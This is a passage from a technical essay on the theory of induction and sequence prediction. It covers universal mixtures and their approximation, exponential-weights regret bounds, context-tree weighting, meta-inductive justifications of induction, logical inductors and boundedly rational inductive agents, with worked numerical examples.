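Li and Teng's results allow a partial reply because, for a fixed machine and horizon, they measure how good an approximation is by a number, the gap η. Choosing the machine to suit the method does not help, because closeness to that machine's mixture guarantees nothing useful under an ordinary machine's. If two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, a gap of η on the first leads to an average excess error of order c + 4ᶜ · η under the second machine's prior. For the machine above, c is about 100 when we compare it with an ordinary one, so the factor multiplying η is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

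This reply does not answer Sterkenburg's second complaint. Even if approximation is a meaningful goal, the theory treats all universal machines alike, so it gives a designer no basis for choosing which mixture to approximate or for judging which of two approximations will do better in the near future. Every approximation also lacks universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he thinks a designer would do better to examine the assumptions that any actual method must make.

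### Choosing the machine by what one already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues, who take Neth and Sterkenburg to be critics of the gold standard, propose choosing a universal machine that can access all the information the learner already has, such as its stored files and the web. They call this the machine's information vantage point. Something is then simple if a short program can produce it, even by looking things up. With web access, a program can fetch the full text of *Hamlet* with a one-line command instead of containing it. Using a different programming language also adds little to a program's length, because a short program can download the language's interpreter.

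By the regret theorem described in the third section, a rival's advantage over the mixture on this machine is at most the further information that its code contains about the data, up to a constant. A rival with a long string of random bits in its code may have enormous complexity, but the bits contain no information about the data, so the mixture loses almost nothing to it. A rival that stores next year's share prices could beat the mixture at predicting them by a wide margin, but nobody could write that rival now.

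This is a good answer to the problem of choosing a machine for the exact mixture. A learner with access to two languages can describe each briefly in terms of the other, perhaps in 200 bits, and a regret of 200 bits is small on a large body of data. For an approximation, the difference may still be huge, because Li and Teng's bound multiplies the gap by 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. That bound covers the worst case, so the actual loss could be far smaller, but a short translation between languages does not by itself make an approximation safe under a change of machine.

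The theorem also gives the programs unlimited time, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data. They describe the mixture as an optimum for inference with infinite computation and say the evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate it is preliminary. Their paper's title, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, claims more than this. The theorem establishes that no one with the same information could do much better than the mixture, but not that a learner with limited time comes near it. If secure generators exist, no feasible learner comes near the mixture on their output.

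Their narrower practical advice is that a general AI system can aim for the regret bound against rivals that use much less computation than it does. A capped mixture already achieves this bound against every rival in its pool, and would do so even if it approximated M very poorly.

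## What can be promised when no hypothesis in the class is true?

A mixture's regret bound holds on every sequence, even if every hypothesis in its pool is false. If the source of the data is uncomputable, or takes too long to compute within the time cap, the mixture may never learn it, but it still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the pool. Sterkenburg calls this standard optimality, as opposed to reliability, which requires the forecasts to converge to the truth.

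Optimality guarantees only that the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, which may itself predict badly. On the first 1,000 symbols of its own diagonal sequence, a capped mixture loses at least 1,000 bits. A hypothesis with weight 2⁻²⁰ loses at most 20 bits less than the mixture, so it loses at least 980 bits. The most we can add is a limit on the total loss. If a fair coin has half the weight, the mixture never loses more than 1,001 bits on 1,000 symbols.

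### Counting wrong guesses

Someone who has to act on a yes or a no may care about the number of wrong guesses rather than log loss, and matching the best predictor in the pool is then harder. Suppose the pool has two predictors, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. Over 1,000 symbols, at least one of them is right 500 times or more. Any deterministic rule for combining them is wrong all 1,000 times on the sequence that contradicts it at every step, so its regret against the better predictor is at least 500 mistakes. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020) uses this case to explain why a forecaster who must give plain guesses cannot be optimal.

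Guessing at random removes the problem if the next symbol does not depend on the forecaster's coin flip. Guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability leads to 500 expected errors on any 1,000 symbols, and the better of always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 may make that many too. The exponential-weights algorithm extends random guessing to any pool of K predictors, which are called experts even when they are programs.

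1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Guess 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight on experts that guess 1.
3. When the symbol arrives, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

On every sequence of N symbols, the expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

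ln K / η + ηN / 8

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at K. If the best expert makes L errors, its weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the final W is at least that. In a round where the algorithm errs with probability p, a fraction p of the weight shrinks, and by Hoeffding's lemma ln W falls by at least ηp − η²/8. Summing over the N rounds gives a final ln W of at most ln K − ηE + η²N/8, where E is the expected number of errors. Combining the two limits on W gives the bound.

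With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.074, and the algorithm is expected to make at most about 186 more errors than the best expert. If the best expert is wrong 3,000 times, the algorithm's expected number of errors is at most about 3,186, and its random choices typically move the actual number by 50 or less. Increasing the pool to a million experts raises the bound only to 263. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the learning rate can decrease gradually, which makes the bound somewhat larger.

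For log loss, the regret against 1,000 equally weighted experts never exceeds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. When the loss is the number of wrong guesses, the regret has to grow with the square root of N. Consider 10,000 fair coin tosses and the two constant predictors. Any method makes 5,000 errors on average, but whichever constant turns out better makes about 4,960 on average, because the tosses rarely split evenly. So an average regret of about 40 is unavoidable, and the upper bound for two experts is 59. Sterkenburg points out that the ordinary Bayesian mixture is exponential weighting with log loss in place of errors and a learning rate of 1.

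The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that randomising assumes the events are independent of the forecaster's draws. He prefers a group of forecasters who split their guesses, so that 63 out of 100 members guess 1 if the weights put 63% on a 1. The group's average error then matches the randomiser's expected error, except for rounding, even if the sequence reacts to the guesses.

### Pools too large to run one by one

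Exponential weighting runs every expert in every round, which is impossible for most interesting pools. Some pools have enough structure for a shortcut.

A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a guess for the next symbol, and each new symbol moves the predictor from one state to another. There are about 10²³ ways to set up a ten-state predictor, but in 1992 Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman described a single randomised predictor whose long-run error rate on every sequence is no higher than that of any finite-state predictor. According to *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024), it randomises only when the evidence for the two symbols is close to even.

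Their method cuts the data into phrases, as Lempel–Ziv compression does. Each phrase is the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase, so 1011010100010 becomes 1, 0, 11, 01, 010, 00, 10. The phrases form a tree, and the predictor moves one step down the tree with each symbol and compares how often a 0 and a 1 have followed from that point. This procedure takes a constant number of steps per symbol, however many finite-state predictors there are. The memory grows with the number of phrases, which is at most about 71,000 for the first million symbols.

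The predictor works because a long enough window of recent symbols is nearly as good as having states. A predictor with S states can store at most log₂ S bits about the distant past, so its states add little to such a window. The convergence can be very slow, though. With a window of k symbols, the general bound on the gap is √(ln S / (2(k + 1))), so it takes a window of about 460 symbols to guarantee coming within five percentage points of every ten-state predictor. On irregular data, phrases do not reach that length in any realistic time.

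Context trees give better guarantees on short data. A context tree determines how many recent symbols matter. For example, it may use one probability whenever the last symbol was 0, but look one symbol further back whenever it was 1. There are more than 10¹⁸¹ trees of depth 10 or less. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the mixture over all of them. For each context s, it stores the probability that an estimator such as Laplace's rule gives to the symbols that have followed s so far, and combines it with the values for the two longer contexts:

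P(s) = ½ · Laplace(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s)

The first half stands for the trees that stop at s, and the second for those that look one symbol further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) is just the estimator's value. Substituting each formula into the one above it gives a weighted sum over all the trees. A new symbol changes the values only for contexts that match the latest data, which is 11 contexts when the maximum depth is 10, so the time per symbol is proportional to the maximum depth.

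The tree in the example has three contexts and a weight of 2⁻⁵ in the mixture. Over 10,000 symbols, the mixture loses at most 5 bits for the choice of tree and about 35 for learning the three probabilities, compared with someone who knew the tree and its best probabilities from the start. The usual version of the algorithm uses a slightly different estimator that roughly halves the second loss.

These guarantees require the trees to stay small relative to the data. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* proves that if the number of contexts may grow in proportion to the length of the data, no predictor, randomised or not, can match the best tree on every sequence. To see why, suppose the data are fair coin tosses and there is one context for every ten symbols. Each context then occurs about ten times, and predicting its majority symbol, chosen in hindsight, is wrong only about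 38% of the time. Every predictor is wrong on half of the tosses on average, so on some sequences its error rate is at least 12 percentage points higher than the best tree's.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) studies a deterministic vote over exponentially many experts, with too little memory to store a weight for each. Its rule drops each expert at its Kth wrong vote and counts the remaining experts' votes with fixed weights. If some expert is wrong fewer than K times, the rule makes on the order of K · log H mistakes, where H is the number of experts. Storing a weight for each expert would reduce this to the order of K + log H. For K = 100 and a million experts, that is roughly 120 mistakes instead of 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

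### What it costs to arrive late

If the pool is infinite, a computable predictor can consult only finitely many experts at a time. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives each expert an entry time. In its setting, the forecaster has to estimate each expert's loss by dividing by the expert's weight, and entry times also keep the tiny weights in an infinite pool from making these estimates arbitrarily large.

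A convenient way to score experts that have not yet entered is to treat the combined forecast as theirs, which keeps their share of the total weight constant until they enter. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick" and attributes it to Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk.

In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) builds such a predictor for a pool that contains every forecaster a primitive-recursive program can compute, meaning a program in which the number of repetitions of each loop is known before the loop starts. Such programs always finish, so a computer can list them, and they include every forecaster that runs in exponential time. Forecaster number e enters at round 2ᵉ − 1 with a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)). The predictor's expected number of extra errors relative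 to that forecaster has two parts, one for the rounds before the forecaster entered and one for learning how good it is. The table shows the bound after a billion rounds.

| Expert | Enters at round | Cost of the missed rounds | Cost of learning | Total, as a share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 31 | about 96,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 | about 123,000 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | about 152,000 | 0.12% |
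| 29 | 536,870,911 | 536,870,911 | about 168,000 | 54% |

As with a growing length cap, letting experts enter earlier would reduce the penalty for missed rounds, but the predictor would have to run more experts. If expert e entered at round e, it would miss only e rounds, but the predictor would have to run a billion experts at round one billion.

Leshem's combined predictor is computable but, by the usual diagonal argument, not primitive recursive. For any primitive-recursive predictor, Leshem constructs a random source on which that predictor is wrong 99% of the time and the combined predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

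A pool of predictors can also be good on sources that no member describes. For example, the rule "guess the majority symbol so far" has an error rate that approaches the lowest possible for every biased coin, without specifying the coin's bias. Leshem's pool contains a predictor with the same property for every computable source that is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics do not change over time and can be learned from one long run. The combined predictor therefore has the property too. It also does as well as possible when several independent sources of this kind take turns on an unknown primitive-recursive schedule, although the resulting data need not be stationary.

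### When a mixture can match a whole class

Daniil Ryabko asked when mixtures are enough for an arbitrary class of measures. The measures need not be computable, and the class may be uncountable, like the class of all biased coins. Suppose first that some member of the class generates the data. A predictor works if its average extra loss per symbol tends to zero. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) proves that if some predictor works for every member, then so does a mixture of countably many members.

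Suppose a mixture over biased coins includes only the rational biases. It then leaves out every coin with an irrational bias, but there are rational biases as close to that coin's as we like, and the extra loss per symbol from using one of them shrinks to zero as the two biases get closer. Such mixtures can also predict processes far outside their class. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* mentions that a mixture built from finite-memory processes predicts every stationary process.

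*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2010) sets out the version of the problem in which the source need not be in the class, and the predictor has to do as well as every member of the class on data from any source. A mixture of members can then fail badly even when some other predictor succeeds.

For example, suppose a class has one predictor for each infinite binary sequence x. The predictor forecasts 50% as long as the data agree with x, and after the first disagreement it gives a 0 a probability of 99% forever. We can match every predictor in this class, with regret that grows only logarithmically, by mixing predictors that forecast 50% up to some step and 99% for a 0 afterwards, one for each possible switching step. A mixture of countably many members of the class itself can do much worse. If the data come from coin tosses, they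 almost certainly match none of the chosen members' sequences, and the weight on members that still agree with the data halves with each toss, on average. After 1,000 tosses this mixture has lost about 2,000 bits, while the member whose sequence matches the data has lost only 1,000.

The two versions of the problem have different answers for stationary processes. If a stationary process generates the data, a single predictor works whichever stationary process it is. But Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) proved that no predictor can succeed on all data for which some stationary process gives accurate forecasts. This is harder because the data can come from sources that are not stationary.

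### Calibration by tossing a coin

Calibration is another goal that requires no true hypothesis. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises, unlike the deterministic ones in the 1985 exchange, can be calibrated on every sequence that does not depend on the forecaster's random draws.

A later and simpler method shows how this works. Suppose all forecasts of rain are multiples of 10%. For each value, we keep a balance, the number of rainy days when we gave that forecast minus the number it implied. If some balance is zero, we use that forecast. Otherwise two neighbouring values have balances of opposite sign, say +20 at 40% and −10 at 50%. We then forecast 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain moves the first balance away from zero and the second towards it, while a dry day does the reverse. Because 20 × 1/3 equals 10 × 2/3, the two effects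 nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The small remaining error comes from the gap between 40% and 50%, and a finer grid of forecasts reduces it.

Two such neighbours always exist. The balance cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so its sign must change from plus to minus somewhere in between.

This method uses no information about the weather, so someone who knows nothing about rain can use it and be well calibrated. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. A constant forecast can also be calibrated, as 50% is on 010101…, but it cannot have small regret against a pool that includes a much better forecaster.

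### From regret to a justification of induction

David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction by its past success, because that argument already relies on induction. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried to show instead that induction succeeds if any method does. His argument failed because a clairvoyant could predict a sequence that has no stable frequencies for induction to find. Schurz instead applies induction to the methods themselves, which he calls meta-induction. We track every available method and weight its forecasts by its past success, so if the clairvoyant does well, we will soon follow the clairvoyant's forecasts.

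He starts from the regret theorem, which shows, without any assumption about the world, that meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method. He then observes that scientific methods have so far predicted better than astrology, guesswork and other alternatives. Meta-induction therefore now favours science, and we are justified in following it. The argument is not circular because a mathematical proof supports the use of past success.

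Sterkenburg thinks this argument largely works, but he argues that its second step needs science to have been far more successful than its rivals, not just the most successful. Suppose we use the exponential weights from the earlier example with 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, and science has made 50 fewer errors than each of the other 999 methods. Science then has the largest weight, but only 4% of the total, so the other methods can together outvote it. A lead of 100 errors gives it 63%, and a lead of 200 gives it more than 99.9%.

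He also argues that the conclusion holds only for now. If another method starts to do better, meta-induction will switch to it, so the argument supports trusting the next scientific forecast but not a policy of always trusting science. Henderson (2023), however, concludes in *Crossing levels metainduction and the problem of induction* that meta-induction has not solved the problem.

I think the theorem supports even the next forecast less than it seems to. The theorem limits the total number of errors over many rounds, and someone who ignores the recommendation today and follows it from tomorrow on adds at most one error to that total. Sterkenburg sees a similar difficulty with appeals to long-run success, which would justify any forecast today, and he relies on the short-run bounds to exclude this. But a bound of 186 errors allows many arbitrary forecasts.

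In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes the second step. One problem is how to identify the inductive methods whose track records we are supposed to check. Schurz and Paul Thorn rely on John Norton's theory, in which local facts determine whether an inductive inference is good. Bakshi replies that track records play no role in this theory. For example, Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of radium chloride from a principle of crystallography, and by Norton's standard the inference was good before it had any record of success.

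The other problem is that many methods have the same track record as science so far but will later make different predictions. One of them predicts whatever science does until the end of 2030 and the opposite afterwards. If the two start with equal weights, they still have equal weights when 2031 begins, so meta-induction gives no advice on the first day. If there are several such rivals, their combined weight exceeds that of science, and meta-induction predicts the opposite of what science does. Giving these methods less weight from the start would be an inductive assumption of the kind the argument was supposed to avoid. Sterkenburg also favours equal weights, because they give the strongest guarantee that holds equally for all the methods.

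People also keep inventing methods, so the pool is not fixed. Sterkenburg (2019), in a companion paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz's case requires a form of optimality that survives an expanding pool. Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) with an optimality theorem for pools that grow less than exponentially. This condition fits the regret bound, which limits the extra error rate after n rounds to order √(ln m / n) for m methods. If m grows like n², or even like 2 to the power √n, the bound tends to zero. If the pool at round n contains every program of up to n bits, m roughly doubles each round and the bound does not tend to zero.

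## What can be promised to a reasoner that tests more algorithms as time passes?

A reasoner can have guarantees against every algorithm in an infinite class, such as all polynomial-time programs, if it tests a few more of them each day. In one construction, logical induction, the reasoner sets probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Another, the boundedly rational inductive agent, makes choices that in the long run earn at least as much as any efficient program reliably promises. Like Leshem's predictor, both are slower than the programs their guarantees cover. Both guarantees hold only in the limit, and neither criterion bounds how long convergence takes.

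### Prices for unproved statements

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output, such as the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, because working it out takes time. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

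*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement based on a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

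Programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n to write its orders, which may depend on that day's prices. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and the labellings allowed on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

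Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents on every later day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, with A priced at 20 cents and B at 30. Buying one share of each costs 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 under every labelling that remains possible.

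A sentence can refer to its own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a trader should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and a trader should sell it. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would trade at every price. The criterion therefore allows only orders that vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that there is some price at which trading stops. Vovk imposed the same condition on his sceptic, with the same effect.

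### Building the market

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues produces each day's prices in four steps.

1. List the traders. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, but it can list all pairs of a program and a polynomial and stop each program when it exceeds its polynomial. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list, and trader number k enters on day k.
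2. Limit the budgets. For every whole number b, make a copy of each trader and scale down its orders whenever they could bring its total loss above b dollars.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

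The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. Here the map takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the results off at $0 and $1. At a list of prices that this map leaves unchanged, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. A search through lists of fractions finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 in total.

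Suppose trader number 20 never risks as much as $1. Its copy with a budget of $1 has weight 2⁻²¹. The other copies together lose at most $2, and the combined trader gains less than $1, so trader 20 can gain at most 3 · 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million. The same calculation gives a finite limit for every trader with limited risk, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A trader's weight limits its winnings here, much as a hypothesis's weight limited the mixture's regret against it in earlier sections.

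### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that some price falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could start to buy a share at 45 cents and complete the purchase at 40, then start to sell at 55 and complete the sale at 60, which keeps its orders continuous. It never owns more than one share, so its risk is below $1, and every full swing earns it at least 10 cents. Infinitely many swings would give it unlimited gains, which the criterion rules out. If this trader is number 20 on the list, the price can make at most about 63 million such swings.

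The settled prices are consistent probabilities. Theorems have a price of $1, and sentences that the axioms refute have a price of $0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the price of the sentence "one or the other is true" is the sum of their prices.

Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is available. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, and the inductor's price for it on day n approaches $1, although running the program might take far more than n days. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents and start again.

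The general statement that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input may still have a price well below $1 if the axioms do not prove it. One might want a reasoner to become certain of the general claim once it has seen all the instances, but Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can do this and also satisfy some other modest requirements that logical inductors meet.

When the truth of the sentences looks random, their prices tend to the frequency with which they are true. For example, suppose no efficient rule can pick out positions among some very remote digits of π where 7 is unusually common. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

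Calibration is guaranteed only when the share of true sentences converges. Suppose the inductor prices the nth sentence of a sequence on day n. Among the sentences it prices at about 80 cents, the share that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where the share does not converge. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block has the same unpredictable truth value. A price of 50 cents is right for each, yet at the end of a block of a billion, most of the sentences so far are true or most are false. The inductor's average error still tends to zero on any efficiently chosen subsequence where a polynomial-time program can find out each outcome before the next price is due. The coin-tossing forecaster of the last section avoids the difficulty because it always receives today's weather before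 it forecasts tomorrow's.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the settled prices strictly dominate the universal mixture M when sentences that the axioms leave undecided represent the unknown symbols of a sequence. No computable predictor dominates M, but the settled prices, like M's predictions, are only limit-computable. The prices on any given day are computable and have no such guarantee.

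### What logical induction leaves out

No program can calculate how long an inductor takes to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any distance, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that distance of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a distance and a later day on which the price is farther than that from $1. One of the two searches would always end, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for axioms strong enough to describe computations.

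The limit on each trader's winnings does not bound how long prices can stay wrong, because a trader collects only when the deductive process settles a sentence. If the process settles the nth sentence in a sequence on day 2ⁿ, it has settled only 29 of them after a billion days. A trader with a small budget has completed few trades by then, so the prices may still be wrong.

The weights also raise the limit on what a trader can win. They fall with a trader's position on the list, so a trader whose program is 30 bits long may be about the billionth and have a weight of about 2 to the power −1,000,000,000, which makes its limit astronomical. The proof would work equally well if the kth trader had a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights also sum to 1, and they would lower this trader's limit to about 6 × 10¹⁸ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definitions for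 clarity, not efficiency.

The search for prices is also extremely slow. With 30 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ price lists, and checking one may require going through all 2³⁰ ways of labelling the sentences true or false.

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. By another diagonal argument, a logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations cannot run in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and take for each day the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader could calculate the price in advance and place a fixed order to buy one share if the price will be below 50 cents and to sell one otherwise. A fixed order does not vary with the prices, so it satisfies the continuity condition. Each trade earns at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence, and the trader can wait for that before trading again, so it would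 exploit the market.

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. Limiting traders more strictly, for example to n² steps, would allow faster inductors that recognise fewer patterns. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses a similar proof to construct a different market, whose prices are close to an equilibrium for a single combined trader. It also criticises logical induction for assuming a set of axioms without explaining why anyone should trust them, and for ignoring the connection between a general claim and its instances. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the subject using the 2016 criterion.

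### Hypotheses that promise a reward

An agent that maximises expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities needs sensible estimates for the options it does not take, and nothing corrects those estimates. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops an alternative that uses only the rewards an agent receives.

In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

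- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has tested the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends, and the rewards in those tests have fallen behind the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent's average reward is, in the long run, at least as high as the average promise of every efficient hypothesis that keeps its promises. This is because the rewards in tests of such a hypothesis never fall behind its promises, so the agent's estimate can be below the hypothesis's promise only finitely often, and the agent's rewards must match its estimates on average.

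For example, suppose that in round t, the agent can take either a known amount or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict those digits with its resources, hypotheses that choose the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2 will on average deliver at least what they promise. The agent therefore learns to take the known amount when it is above 1/2 and the digit when it is below.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and in each round it bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that breaks its promises loses money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows to infinity over time, so even a discredited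 hypothesis is eventually tested again. AIXItl, by contrast, admits a program only after finding a proof that its estimates are valid.

The promises make the tests fair because they can take the available options into account. If the agent compared average rewards instead, a rule that always picks the best option could look worse than a poor rule, because the agent might have tested the good rule only in rounds where every option was bad.

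### An option that pays only if the agent refuses it

The reward of an option can depend on what the agent chooses. In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, option A always gives a reward of 1/2, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 if it chooses B. An agent cannot both know the value of every option here and always choose the best one, because B would be worth more if it chose A, and A would be worth more if it chose B.

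A deterministic agent also cannot achieve low regret here, because whichever option it takes, the other would have given 1/2 more reward. After a million rounds its regret is 500,000.

An inductive agent avoids this difficulty. Following the hypothesis "take A and expect 1/2" always yields 1/2, so the agent must earn 1/2 on average. Since B yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take A in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

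Suppose the auction has only this hypothesis, as number 1, and a rival, number 2, that recommends B and promises 1. In round t, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(t · i²), one of the formulas that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. The rival saves its allowance until it can bid more than 1/2, wins, receives nothing and starts saving again. If the opening tie goes to hypothesis 1, the rival wins only seven times in the first million rounds, the first four times in rounds 5, 34, 249 and 1,837. The agent loses 3.5 units of reward out of 500,000 through these tests.

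A randomising agent could also achieve low regret if the environment cannot foresee its random draws. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on this, and they argue that low regret can be the wrong goal. In another of their examples, the agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second always gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first gets 3/4 per round and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always chooses the second gets 1/4 per round and has no regret.

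The criterion depends only on the reward in the current round, so it never requires an agent to give up something now for a later gain. When two such agents play a game against each other, their play can settle near almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may learn to cooperate, but the theory does not predict that they will.

An agent of this kind cannot belong to the class of hypotheses it covers. Suppose it covered all hypotheses that run within some time limit and kept to that limit itself. A hypothesis could then run the agent, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would keep promising more than the agent's estimate, but the agent would never take its recommendation and so never test it, contradicting the assumption that the agent covers it. The argument needs only infinitely many rounds with at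 least two options and an estimate below 1. The agent's running time can exceed the limit by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes, but the more slowly the factor grows, the later hypotheses enter.

### What a finite life allows

Neither criterion constrains what happens in any finite period. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary ones, it would still be a logical inductor, because the change affects any trader's gains by only a finite amount. An inductive agent could likewise choose foolishly for a billion rounds and still meet its criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues say no theory can tell us how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, so they require only that the agent learn in the limit.

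A reasoner with a finite life has to rely on a particular algorithm, such as the auction, which gives usable bounds. The agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the allowance paid out so far. A hypothesis that always keeps a promise of 1/2 never loses money, so once its allowance has reached 1/2, the agent's estimate never falls below 1/2 again. How long this takes depends on the choice of allowance.

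| | Allowance 1/(t · i²) | Allowance 1/(√t · i²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until hypothesis 5 can bid 1/2 | about 151,000 | 49 |
| Rounds until hypothesis 10 can bid 1/2 | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 660 |
| Rounds until hypothesis 20 can bid 1/2 | about 4 × 10⁸⁶ | about 10,100 |
| Largest average overestimate after 1,000,000 rounds | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

With the larger allowance, if hypothesis 10 always keeps a promise of 1/2, the agent earns at least about 496,400 in a million rounds, compared with the 500,000 it would earn by following that hypothesis from the start. However, the agent also tests bad hypotheses more often. In the example with options A and B, it would take B about 1,000 times in a million rounds instead of seven.

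The bound on overestimation is useful only for hypotheses near the top of the list. There are about a billion programs of up to 29 bits, and giving each of them enough allowance to bid 1/2 takes about 500 million units, so the bound becomes informative only after many more than 500 million rounds. Exponential weighting handles large pools far better because it updates every expert's record in every round. The auction learns only about the option that the agent takes, so it has to test each hypothesis separately.
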